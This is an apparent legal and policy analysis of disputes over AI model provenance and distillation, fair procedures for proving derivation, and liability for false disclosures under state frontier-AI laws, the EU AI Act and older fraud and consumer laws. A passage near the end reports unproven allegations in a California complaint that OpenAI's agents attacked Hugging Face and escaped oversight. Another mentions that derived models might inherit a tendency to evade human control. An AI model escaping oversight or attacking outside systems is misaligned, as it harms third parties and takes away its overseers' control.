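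Published research shows that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Both groups disclosed what they did, and their papers are not evidence of fraudulent accounts or of how anyone trained Kimi K3.

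### The replies

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory, but Moonshot had already responded to earlier claims about K3. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that on 21 July Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, attributed K3's performance to original work on its architecture and denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticised K3, also accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. But Huang's denial and the American allegation could both be true, since distillation doesn't rule out an original design.

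Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that Moonshot would therefore have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, in a post quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. This is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, but a weaker answer to the claim that Moonshot used some of them late in training. The K2 Team, working on a much smaller model, did everything after its middle phase of training in 13.3 days. A dated record of K3's final training data would settle the point better than the release dates do.

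Other researchers objected that the officials had offered no justification, and that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. LawAI argues that trade secret law doesn't seem to cover mass distillation either, because the distiller receives the kind of output any legitimate user could get. The answer might be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but LawAI says there is no evidence that they have. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step, but that narration may differ from the hidden reasoning that produced the answers. The clearest wrong is therefore breach of the providers' terms, and the accusers would have to make a separate legal argument that distillation is "theft".

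China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as normal in the industry, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson also rejected the accusations but said she had not read the specific reports. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

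The importance of distillation is also disputed. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both views may be too general, since Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes the benefits as very uneven, with large gains in areas where a developer lacks its own training pipeline.

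On the public evidence, some Chinese developers have certainly trained models on outputs from American models, and somebody likely collected those outputs in bulk through fraudulent accounts. Moonshot is alleged to have used Fable 5 to train K3, but no neutral examiner is known to have checked this.

### Who should have to prove what

A fair procedure has to settle who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced (the burden of persuasion) and who must supply the evidence on each point (the burden of production). The two burdens can fall on different parties. If Aldwick accuses Northmere of deriving Heron 2 from Aldwick's model, Aldwick might have to persuade the decision-maker, while Northmere has to produce the training logs because it holds them.

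The burden of persuasion should depend on what is at stake. The Korean ministry could reasonably expect each team to prove that it qualified, because the teams were applying for public money. But a company that faces a fine or an official accusation of theft should not have to prove its innocence. The burden of production is harder to assign in general, because sometimes the developer has the best evidence and sometimes the accuser does.

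The Korean and American disputes suggest a procedure with six steps.

#### 1. Define the standard beforehand

The definition should include borderline examples, such as a frozen component, a component that was trained further, a copied design, and training data from another model. The last is easy to forget, but without it Northmere could start from random weights, train Heron only on a foreign model's answers, and argue that it had satisfied the Korean rule.

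An ambiguous standard should normally be interpreted in the developer's favour, because the rule-maker could have clarified it by adding a sentence. The opposing argument is that a developer knows about its own unusual choices long before anyone else and can easily ask about them. That argument holds only if the rule-maker answers promptly and shares its answers with every competitor.

#### 2. Identify the exact claim

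Aldwick should say which version of Heron it means, which version of its own model it believes Northmere copied, which part was copied, and whether it is alleging copied weights or distillation. Ko's accusation was wrong, but it was specific enough for Upstage to answer in a day. If the claim against Moonshot is only that it stole American technology, Moonshot has nothing that specific to answer.

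The burden of being specific belongs mainly to the accuser, since nobody can disprove an accusation that lacks dates or details. But outsiders rarely know exactly what happened inside a company, so Aldwick should be able to amend its claim after seeing some of the evidence. And if Northmere advertises that it trained Heron "from scratch", it should have to explain what it means by the phrase.

#### 3. Preserve the records

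A specific written claim should oblige Northmere to keep its starting weights, training logs and data inventory, even if the evidence for the claim is weak. Storing these records costs little, and Northmere can do it without disclosing them. The main argument for requiring stronger evidence first is that rivals could make repeated claims to force a company to store enormous quantities of data. Limiting the duty to the model and period named in the claim would remove most of that burden.

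The accuser in a distillation dispute also needs to keep records. If Anthropic saved only its totals and discarded the underlying requests and answers, no examiner could later compare those answers with a Chinese company's training data.

#### 4. Let the developer answer

Aldwick should produce evidence that would be surprising if Heron were independent before Northmere has to open its files. A test result qualifies if it comes with the same measurement for unrelated models. That comparison would have exposed the weakness in Ko's figure. Without this requirement, accusations are too easy to make. Ko needed only one calculation to accuse Upstage, which then had to disclose its whole training record to an audience that could have included competitors.

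The best argument for a lower threshold is that only the developer can settle the matter quickly. This argument is strongest when the developer receives public money, because taxpayers have an interest in the answer. Upstage showed that a company with good records can immediately answer even a weak accusation. A smaller company might need several weeks, so the procedure should set a deadline and allow extensions. Until the decision is final, the decision-maker should also consider late explanations that could change the result, and explain why if it refuses one.

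The September advisory recommends nearly the opposite for suspected distillers. It advises American companies to give these users worse answers without telling them, since a warning would help a real distiller find another way to access the model. An innocent customer with unusually heavy use would get poorer answers and have no chance to object. If companies adopt this measure, they should have to review each case and restore full service when the suspicion proves wrong.

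#### 5. Use independent examiners

The ten outside specialists in Korea examined all five teams, including those nobody had accused, so the inquiry didn't depend on which company had the loudest critics. Outside examiners can also see evidence that the parties can't show each other. In the K3 dispute, examiners could compare Anthropic's saved answers with Moonshot's training data without giving either company the other's files.

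Each side should have to give the examiners the evidence that only it holds. The accuser should provide its test code and request logs, and the developer should provide its training records. The consequences of a refusal are more controversial. In a competition, the decision-maker can reasonably assume that missing records would not have helped the applicant. If the developer faces a penalty, its refusal should count as evidence against it but should not be enough to prove the claim, especially if a foreign law forbids it to hand over the records. An accuser that refuses should be treated as having failed to prove its claim.

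The American and Chinese governments would first have to agree on examiners they both trust. According to the commerce ministry's statement, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and they could discuss the choice of examiners there. Until they agree, American companies could at least let an outside auditor check their evidence and publish a conclusion.

#### 6. Publish the reasons

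A decision should include the claim, the standard, the kinds of evidence the examiners saw and the finding. "Not established" should be a possible finding, because weak evidence of copying doesn't prove that a model is independent.

The Korean ministry explained in January why Naver had failed, but it withheld most teams' scores to avoid harming them. It withheld scores again in August, when it eliminated Motif Technologies, which had joined for the second round. According to Money Today (2026), Motif had the best result of the four teams on one major benchmark and high marks for technical independence. The ministry released the scores after complaints of a "blind evaluation". *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. Motif could not have known from the result alone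 that it had done worse with the experts and users.

Whichever side wants part of the examiners' reasons kept secret should have to justify it. A developer may need to protect its training methods, and an accuser may need to hide how it detects distillation, since publishing the warning signs would help distillers avoid them. Neither need justifies withholding the finding itself. If the examiners clear a developer, it should be able to require the accuser to publish a correction wherever the accuser made the accusation.

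## Proving a false disclosure and holding the company liable

To hold Northmere liable for hiding that it built Heron on Aldwick's model, an enforcer would have to prove Heron's origin and also show that Northmere made a statement covered by a particular law, that the false part mattered, and usually that Northmere was at fault. California, New York and Illinois ban some false statements by frontier developers, but those bans concern catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. Enforcers would have to pursue many lies about a model's origins under older laws against deceiving consumers, investors or the government.

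### The wording of the state bans

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, forbids frontier developers to make any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" arising from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The ban also covers a large frontier developer's statements "about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the published document on how it handles such risks.

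The New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 use the same operative words.

All three laws exempt any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions. Suppose an engineer at Northmere checks a single file, and the chief scientist then sincerely announces that the company removed dangerous biology papers from its training data. The announcement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. The exception makes the ban work much like a negligence rule, because the state can win without proving that anyone lied on purpose. The laws don't specify who must prove good faith, but courts usually give that burden to the party relying on an exception.

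California's legislators added the exception during debate on the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the amendments made to answer opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception makes sense because risk assessments are partly predictions, and a company that could be fined for an honest mistake would publish as little as possible.

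The penalties apply to fewer companies than the bans on false statements do. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out that only large frontier developers can incur one. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without facing a penalty under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

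### What an enforcer must prove

Suppose Northmere is a large frontier developer and publishes a summary of Heron's risk assessment. The summary states that Northmere removed papers on biological weapons from the training data, but its engineers never ran the filter. California's Attorney General would have to show that each part of the case was more likely true than not.

| What the case requires | How it applies to Northmere | Useful evidence |
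|---|---|---|
| A covered statement | Northmere published the claim, and it concerns the management of catastrophic risk | A dated copy of the page, and a record of who approved it |
| Falsity | The papers were still in the data that the training software read | Training logs and the data inventory |
| Materiality | Customers or safety evaluators would have acted differently if they had known | Their testimony, contracts and test plans |
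| State of mind | Northmere either knew or had not checked properly | Engineers' messages from before publication |
| No valid defence | Northmere cannot show that it was honest and reasonable | The same messages, and Northmere's checking procedures |

The ban extends beyond official filings, so an interview or a sales email could also count as a statement. It also covers misleading statements. For example, Northmere might truthfully write that it had filtered its web data for dangerous biology, but this would mislead readers if most of the dangerous papers came from a collection it had bought and never filtered.

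The state laws don't define "materially", so a court would probably apply the usual test of whether the truth could have changed somebody's decision. If Northmere reported removing 99.3 per cent of the papers but had removed 99.1 per cent, few people would have acted differently if they had known the true figure.

State of mind is often the hardest part to prove. A provenance test can show that Heron came from another model, but not whether the person who wrote the press release knew. A message from an engineer warning that the claim was wrong would be stronger evidence of knowledge than another test. In Illinois, the yearly audit may also help from 2028, since the auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs to check compliance.

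Northmere might also argue that the state sued too late. SB 53's penalty section sets no deadline, so California's general one-year limit on suits for penalties owed to the state may apply. An investigation that starts with a slow exchange of letters could use up most of that year.

### Whether the bans cover lies about training data or base models

A developer might falsely claim in a press release, "We trained Heron from scratch." Whether the bans cover that claim depends on how broadly a court reads "about catastrophic risk".

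A false statement about a model's origins arguably falls under the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers arising from a frontier model's development as well as its use, and choosing another company's weights as a starting point is part of development. A derived model can inherit hidden behaviour from its base, including a tendency to evade human control, which is one of the three dangers in the definition. Someone who believed that no earlier model was involved would underestimate that danger, so the statement could mislead them about the risk without mentioning it. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally, and New York's legislature found that the public needs "timely and accurate information", according to the New York State Senate's text of the act.

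The argument against reading the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk broadly is that almost every fact about a model bears on its dangers, including its size and its developers' skill. If that were enough, the legislatures would hardly have needed a separate ban on lies about safety frameworks, which deal only with catastrophic risk. They also listed what a transparency report must contain and left out training data and base models. California had already dealt with training data in AB 2013. Courts tend to read penalty laws narrowly when the wording is unclear, and a ban on speech with no clear limit would invite a First Amendment challenge.

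The narrow reading is stronger for a bare claim about a base model or a dataset, because "about" normally refers to a statement's subject and the Assembly committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach". But the ban can cover the same lie if the company adds a few words to it.

| False statement by Northmere | Do the bans cover it? |
|---|---|
| "We trained Heron only on licensed books." | Almost certainly not |
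| "We trained Heron from scratch." | Probably not on its own |
| "We trained Heron from scratch, so nobody else can have taught it to evade our control." | Probably |
| "We removed research on making pathogens from the training data." | Yes, if Northmere presents this as a safeguard |
| "We screened the base model, as our safety framework requires." | Yes, if Northmere is a large developer |

Hiding a base model can also lead to a penalty without any false statement about risk. The states can penalise a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". If Aldwick's computing takes Heron 2 over the threshold, Northmere owes the public a transparency report, even if it doesn't disclose the base model. The good-faith exception doesn't apply to missing documents, so even an honest mistake about the threshold could be a violation, though the violation's severity affects the penalty.

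A developer can also widen its own liability through the promises it makes in its framework. If Northmere's framework promises to check the origin of every base model, Northmere commits one violation by skipping the check and another by falsely claiming to have done it. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

### The EU's fine for a wrong answer

The European Commission has to show that it made a valid request, that the answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and that the provider was at least negligent. It doesn't have to show any link to catastrophic risk. By choosing the question, the Commission largely decides which false statements can lead to a fine. If the question was vague, though, Northmere could defend an answer that omitted Aldwick's model by arguing that the Commission hadn't asked about base models.

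The Commission has punished wrong answers under other laws. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during its review of the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had said it could not reliably match users' Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, but the Commission found that Facebook's staff knew in 2014 that this was possible. The case depended on what the company's employees knew, and a case about a hidden base model probably would too.

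A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching the disclosure duties themselves, so a false public summary can lead to a fine even if no official ever asks about it.

### Consumer protection law

A company that sells Heron with a false story about its origins may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws may deceive consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The agency is evidently willing to apply its existing powers to undisclosed choices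 about how a model behaves. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act.

California's Unfair Competition Law is a bigger threat. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Customers who lost money can sue for refunds and an order to stop the violations. In a 2011 case against the lock maker Kwikset, California's Supreme Court let customers sue over working locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." because the customers said they would not have bought the locks without that label. A customer who chose Heron because Northmere called it American-built could make the same argument.

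The Unfair Competition Law also lets enforcers sue over business practices that break other laws. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so this is the obvious way to punish a false description of training data. SB 53 forbids small frontier developers to lie but sets no penalty for them, so an enforcer could try the same approach there. The developer would reply that legislators deliberately chose not to penalise small companies.

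To prove materiality, California could use its own argument from the xAI case. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state told the court AB 2013's disclosures help consumers compare AI products. If so, a false disclosure can affect their choices. xAI's contrary claim, that the public has little use for the information, would also serve as a defence. Evidence from actual buyers would be more persuasive than either claim. A hospital that had rejected every product built on a Chinese model could easily show that Heron's base model mattered to it.

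In New York, private parties can sue over deceptive business practices, but only the Attorney General can sue over unfair or abusive ones (Hinshaw, *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, 2026). A lie told only to a regulator may not be a consumer matter.

California is testing its consumer law against OpenAI. The state opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The state sued in mid-November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and dangerous development.

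The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These allegations are unproven. The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law but not SB 53, although the alleged statements bear much more directly on catastrophic risk than a claim about a base model would. California could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, as one of the laws that OpenAI's business practices allegedly broke.

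The complaint also illustrates how hard it is to prove what a company knew. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An enforcer investigating a false claim about training data would need internal messages and logs, and could meet the same resistance.

### Investors, government contracts and licences

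Northmere could also deceive the people who buy its shares. Under federal securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove a material falsehood or half-truth in connection with the purchase or sale of securities and, under the main fraud rule, intent or recklessness. Investors who bought or sold can sue for damages, but they must also prove that they relied on the falsehood and that it caused their loss. The rule applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. Customers who own no shares cannot sue under it, and silence alone does not violate the main ban on misstatements.

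In January 2025 the Commission found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI voice system to drive-through restaurants, had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the system's early units. It imposed no fine. The case shows that the source of a product's AI can be material to investors, at least when the product is central to the business.

If Northmere sells Heron to a federal agency, the False Claims Act may apply. If the contract forbids models derived from Chinese ones, and Northmere requests payment knowing that Heron breaks this rule, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a manager cannot avoid liability by refusing to open the engineer's email. The Justice Department can sue, and so can a whistleblower on the government's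 behalf. The whistleblower usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of any money recovered.

The government must also prove that the falsehood was material to payment. If officials knew about the base model and kept paying, Northmere would have a strong defence. The parties may also dispute the size of the loss. On a $10 million contract, the government might claim the whole price as its loss and seek three times that amount, $30 million. If Heron worked well, Northmere would argue that the loss was only the difference in value between the model promised and the one delivered.

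A false statement can also breach a licence. If a base model's licence requires a notice naming the model, the owner may be able to end the licence, seek damages or ask a court to stop distribution. The damages may be small when the model was free, so the threat of a court order stopping distribution will usually matter more.

| Route | Who can sue or impose a fine | Fault required | Main consequence |
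|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on false statements | State attorneys general | Honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Civil penalty |
| EU fine for a wrong answer | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Fine based on turnover |
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission | None | Order, with penalties for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, customers who lost money | Usually none | Penalties for the state, refunds for customers |
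| Securities fraud | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors who traded | Intent or recklessness | Penalties or damages |
| False Claims Act | Justice Department, whistleblowers | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Triple damages and penalties |
| Licence | Usually the model's owner | Usually none | Damages or loss of the licence |

Several of these can apply to one lie. The New York and Illinois frontier laws expressly preserve other legal remedies, although neither gives private parties a new right to sue. If Northmere falsely told customers, investors and an agency that it had trained Heron from scratch, each could bring a separate case but would have to prove the elements of its own claim.

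### When a supplier provided the false information

Suppose Aldwick tells Northmere that it trained its model from scratch, when it actually started from a Chinese model. Northmere builds Heron 2 on Aldwick's weights and repeats the claim to its customers.

Northmere made its own statement, so it can't avoid liability just by blaming Aldwick. But its innocence would be a good defence under laws that require fault. If the state bans cover the claim, liability under them would depend on whether Northmere's trust in Aldwick was reasonable. A written assurance might be enough for a minor component, but for the base model of its main product, a court could expect Northmere to ask for the first training logs and compare the weights with those of well-known open models. Skipping the comparison would be harder to justify because it takes little effort.

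The New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026) preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. The clause doesn't mention false statements, but Northmere could still use Aldwick's deception as evidence of its own good faith.

Consumer law is stricter, because the Federal Trade Commission could seek an order against Northmere even though Northmere believed what it told customers. The commission could also pursue Aldwick if Aldwick had given Northmere deceptive marketing material to pass on. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, Aldwick might be the only company liable, since the act covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. In 2014 Samsung's American subsidiary paid $2.3 million to settle allegations that it had given resellers wrong information about where it made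 its products, causing them to bill the government for goods from a prohibited country.

In the EU, Northmere might avoid a fine if it answered the Commission carefully and named Aldwick as its source. It could accurately say "Aldwick told us that it used no earlier model, and we have not verified this", but not "Heron 2 contains no Chinese model". The Commission could then ask Aldwick directly if Aldwick was a provider under the AI Act.

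Once Northmere learns that the claim on its website is false, it can no longer say it is acting in good faith if it leaves the claim up. It should correct the page, tell customers who relied on the claim, and review any filing that used the same information.

### When a company is sold after filing

The form of a sale usually determines who is liable afterward. If a buyer acquires Northmere's shares, Northmere remains the same legal person and stays liable for its earlier statements. The buyer is not normally liable for them, although the liability may reduce the value of its shares. In a merger, the surviving company takes over the liabilities of the one that disappears.

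A buyer that acquires only the Heron model and other assets normally takes on only the liabilities it accepts in the contract. American courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is really the old company under a new name or the sale was a fraud on creditors. The buyer is also responsible for any new statement it makes after the sale, including when it copies Northmere's false account of Heron's training into its own documents.

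If the buyer of Northmere's shares leaves an old error in the New York or Illinois ownership filing, the daily penalty can keep growing under the new management.

A sale can also expose Northmere to larger penalties, because the new parent's revenue may make Northmere a large frontier developer. The laws don't specify whether the revenue of a parent that buys Northmere this year counts towards last year's total, but a cautious buyer would assume that it does. If Northmere repeats a false claim about catastrophic risk after the sale, a claim that previously carried no penalty under the frontier laws could carry one of up to $1 million.

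A similar question arises in the EU over whose turnover sets the maximum fine. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3 per cent of the provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a small subsidiary's turnover may be far below €15 million, while 3 per cent of a large parent's could be hundreds of millions. In competition cases, the Commission often treats a parent and the subsidiary it controls as one business, but it is not settled whether the same approach applies to fines under the AI Act.

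### How contracts shift the loss

Companies can't contract out of liability to a regulator, but they can agree on who bears the cost. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and a company can breach one even if it honestly believed the fact. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses.

In the example of the deceptive supplier, suppose Aldwick had warranted that its weights did not come from an earlier model. After the truth emerges, Northmere pays a $1 million penalty, refunds customers $4 million and spends $5 million replacing the base model, for a total loss of $10 million. If the contract limits Aldwick's liability to the $3 million that Northmere paid for the weights, Northmere still loses $7 million. It might recover more by proving that Aldwick lied, because courts often refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of fraud.

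Northmere should therefore ask for a specific warranty. A warranty that "the model complies with all applicable laws" would not help if no law required Aldwick to disclose its base model. A better warranty would list every model whose weights or outputs Aldwick used, describe the data, and require Aldwick to report any error it discovers. The contract should also give Northmere access to the underlying records, since Northmere could recover very little under the warranty if Aldwick went bankrupt.

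Companies that download open weights usually get no such protection. The standard licences offer the model "as is", and there may be no supplier to negotiate with. Northmere would have to rely on its own checks or pay a hosting company willing to provide a warranty.

When one company buys another, the seller's warranties often expire after a year or two, but the European Commission generally has at least five years to impose a fine. The buyer can ask for longer warranties on training data, base models and ownership, or hold back part of the price until the main risks have passed. A court may refuse to let a company pass on a penalty for its own deliberate lie.

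### Comparing the penalties

Suppose that a large developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. For a misleading answer to the European Commission, the ceiling is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. In California, one false statement covered by SB 53 costs at most $1 million. In New York, an ownership error that stays uncorrected for 200 days costs:

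200 × $1,000 = $200,000

The following table treats a dollar as worth a euro for simplicity.

| Breach | Maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU: misleading answer to a formal request | €600 million | 3% |
| California: one covered false statement | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York or Illinois: first covered false statement | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York or Illinois: each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% |
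| New York: ownership error uncorrected for 200 days | $200,000 | 0.001% |

These figures are current, but one online copy of the New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026) still shows the $10 million ceiling that the March 2026 amendment replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's penalties as mirroring New York's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same amounts. New York's filing duty begins in January 2027, so no developer can accumulate 200 days of penalties before July of that year.

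The $200,000 figure also depends on when the daily penalties start. The New York State Senate's text penalises each day on which a company "fails to correct false information". That could mean every day since the filing, or only the days after the company learned of the error. If the office pointed out the mistake on day 170, the narrower interpretation would reduce the penalty to about $30,000.

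The company may also face a penalty beyond the daily one. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Wiley interprets the $1 million penalty as covering a disclosure statement that a company never filed. New York could argue that a false statement isn't a "compliant document" either, which would bring the maximum for a first violation to $1.2 million. The good-faith exception wouldn't protect the company from this penalty because it applies only to the ban on false statements.

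The state laws don't define what counts as a single violation. If a company repeated one lie in a report, a blog post and an interview, California might count one violation or three. California would have to count 600 violations to reach the EU's maximum fine, so in an ordinary case its penalties will stay below that maximum however it counts.

California's Unfair Competition Law could come much closer. If Northmere made a false claim to 100,000 subscribers and a court counted one violation for each, the maximum would be:

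100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

A court would probably award less, since it must consider factors such as the seriousness of the conduct and the company's wealth. Still, in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law. A false claim about a base model could therefore cost a developer with many Californian customers far more under ordinary consumer law than under the statutes written for frontier AI.

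Nobody yet knows how enforcers will use the new penalties. By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty for a false statement under SB 53, the New York and Illinois bans had not taken effect, and the European Commission had announced no fine on a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The Facebook fine suggests the Commission may set fines well below the maximum. Merger law allowed a fine of up to 1 per cent of turnover for each of Facebook's two infringements, but Facebook paid €110 million for both, less than half of 1 per cent of its turnover.

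## When an individual can be held liable under existing law

If Northmere hides the base model of Heron 2, the penalties in the frontier AI laws fall on Northmere and probably not on the people who hid it. Those people are more likely to face liability under older laws on fraud and false statements, which apply to individuals as well as companies. Under most of these laws, an enforcer has to prove what each person did and knew, so it isn't enough that someone else at the company knew the truth.

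### Whom the AI laws penalise

| Provision | Who is liable | Could that be an individual? |
|---|---|---|
| California: civil penalties | A large frontier developer | Only in theory |
| New York and Illinois: penalties sought by the attorney general | A large frontier developer | Only in theory |
| New York and Illinois: daily penalties over the ownership filing | "Any person" | Unsettled, but probably not an employee |
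| EU: fines under Article 101 | The provider of a general-purpose model | Yes, if the individual is the provider |

The penalty section of California's SB 53 applies to "a large frontier developer". AGORA's copy of the bill defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which, read literally, might include the engineer who started the training run. But a large developer must also meet the revenue test and publish a safety framework on "its internet website", and these requirements fit a company much better than its staff.

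A founder who controls Northmere is one of its affiliates, because the New York State Senate's text defines "person" to include an individual. Any business revenue the founder has would therefore count towards the $500 million threshold. Being an affiliate doesn't make the founder liable, because the penalty clauses name the developer but not its affiliates.

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes "a natural or legal person" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a lone programmer who sold a general-purpose model could qualify. Under Article 101, the European Commission could fine the programmer up to €15 million, though any fine must be proportionate. Northmere's employees are not providers, and a lawyer does not become one by answering the Commission on Northmere's behalf. Individuals may still face charges under national laws on fraud or false documents, which vary by member state.

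### Whether "any person" includes an executive

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which requires the ownership filing, is worded more loosely. In the New York State Senate's text, the state can impose penalties if "any person" operates without a filing, "submits false information in its disclosure" or fails to pay its share of the costs. The penalty grows each day that "the entity" fails to file or to correct the information.

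An enforcer could argue that "any person" includes an executive because "person" is defined to include individuals. Most of the section and the separate penalty section in the New York State Legislature's text refer to a "large frontier developer", so the use of "any person" may be deliberate. A lawyer who uploads a false statement also "submits" it in the ordinary sense of the word.

The case against this reading is stronger. The false information has to be in "its disclosure", meaning the developer's, and the developer owes the costs. The daily penalty depends on what "the entity" fails to do, and elsewhere the section refers to "persons or entities", which seems to distinguish entities from individuals. The drafters may have written "any person" only because the law defines a developer as a person.

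The literal reading would also produce strange results. An employee who left Northmere on day 20 could no longer correct the filing, but the penalty would keep growing. The lawyer who uploaded the form would be easier to hold liable than the manager who invented the false answer.

The section doesn't specify who pays, so it could also be read a third way, to mean that a false submission by any person triggers a penalty that the company owes. This reading gives both "any person" and "the entity" a meaning, and it would make Northmere pay for an employee's lie even if its directors knew nothing about it.

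The Illinois General Assembly's final text counts each day "the person fails" to correct false information. Under that text, an executive therefore cannot argue from the words "the entity", which slightly weakens the executive's position, but can still argue from "its disclosure" and the unpaid costs. No court had interpreted either provision by early December 2026, since neither takes effect until January.

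Neither law makes the contacts named in a filing answerable for its accuracy.

Even if the daily penalty does not apply to executives, New York's frontier law preserves remedies under other laws (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). Several of those remedies clearly apply to individuals.

### False statements to federal agencies

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, whether or not the person is under oath. Prosecutors must prove that:

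- the person made a false statement, used a false document, or concealed a fact they had a duty to disclose
- the fact was material, meaning that it could have influenced a federal decision
- the matter was within the federal government's jurisdiction
- the person acted knowingly and willfully, which generally means that they knew the statement was false and knew it was unlawful to make it

The usual maximum sentence is five years. A lie can violate the section even if the agency didn't believe it, and even if the person volunteered the information. An executive who joins a voluntary federal programme and lies about how the company trained a model could therefore commit a crime.

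A misleading statement that is literally true is harder to prosecute. In *Thompson v. United States*, a 2025 case about a similar statute on loans, the Supreme Court held that a ban on false statements did not cover misleading but true ones. If a manager wrote that Northmere had trained Heron 2 "on our own servers with our own data", and that was true of the last two weeks of work, prosecutors might have to charge concealment or fraud instead.

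Under a general rule of federal criminal law, someone who willfully causes an unsuspecting colleague to file a false document is as guilty as if they had filed it personally.

### False filings made only with a state

Section 1001 doesn't ordinarily cover a filing made only with New York or Illinois, because a state agency applying state law is not part of the federal government. Courts have made exceptions for state programmes that the federal government funds or supervises, such as Medicaid, but the ownership filings involve neither federal money nor federal supervision. If Northmere attached a copy of its state filing to a bid for a federal contract, however, section 1001 would cover the copy.

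Prosecutors could not easily use the wire fraud statute instead. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), they accused two men of concealing that they were the true owners of a business that held a Louisiana video poker licence. The Supreme Court overturned the men's mail fraud convictions because the fraud statutes protect only money and property, and a licence is not "property" while the state still holds it. Prosecutors would face much the same problem if a developer hid an owner in its New York AI filing, unless the lie also cheated the state of money.

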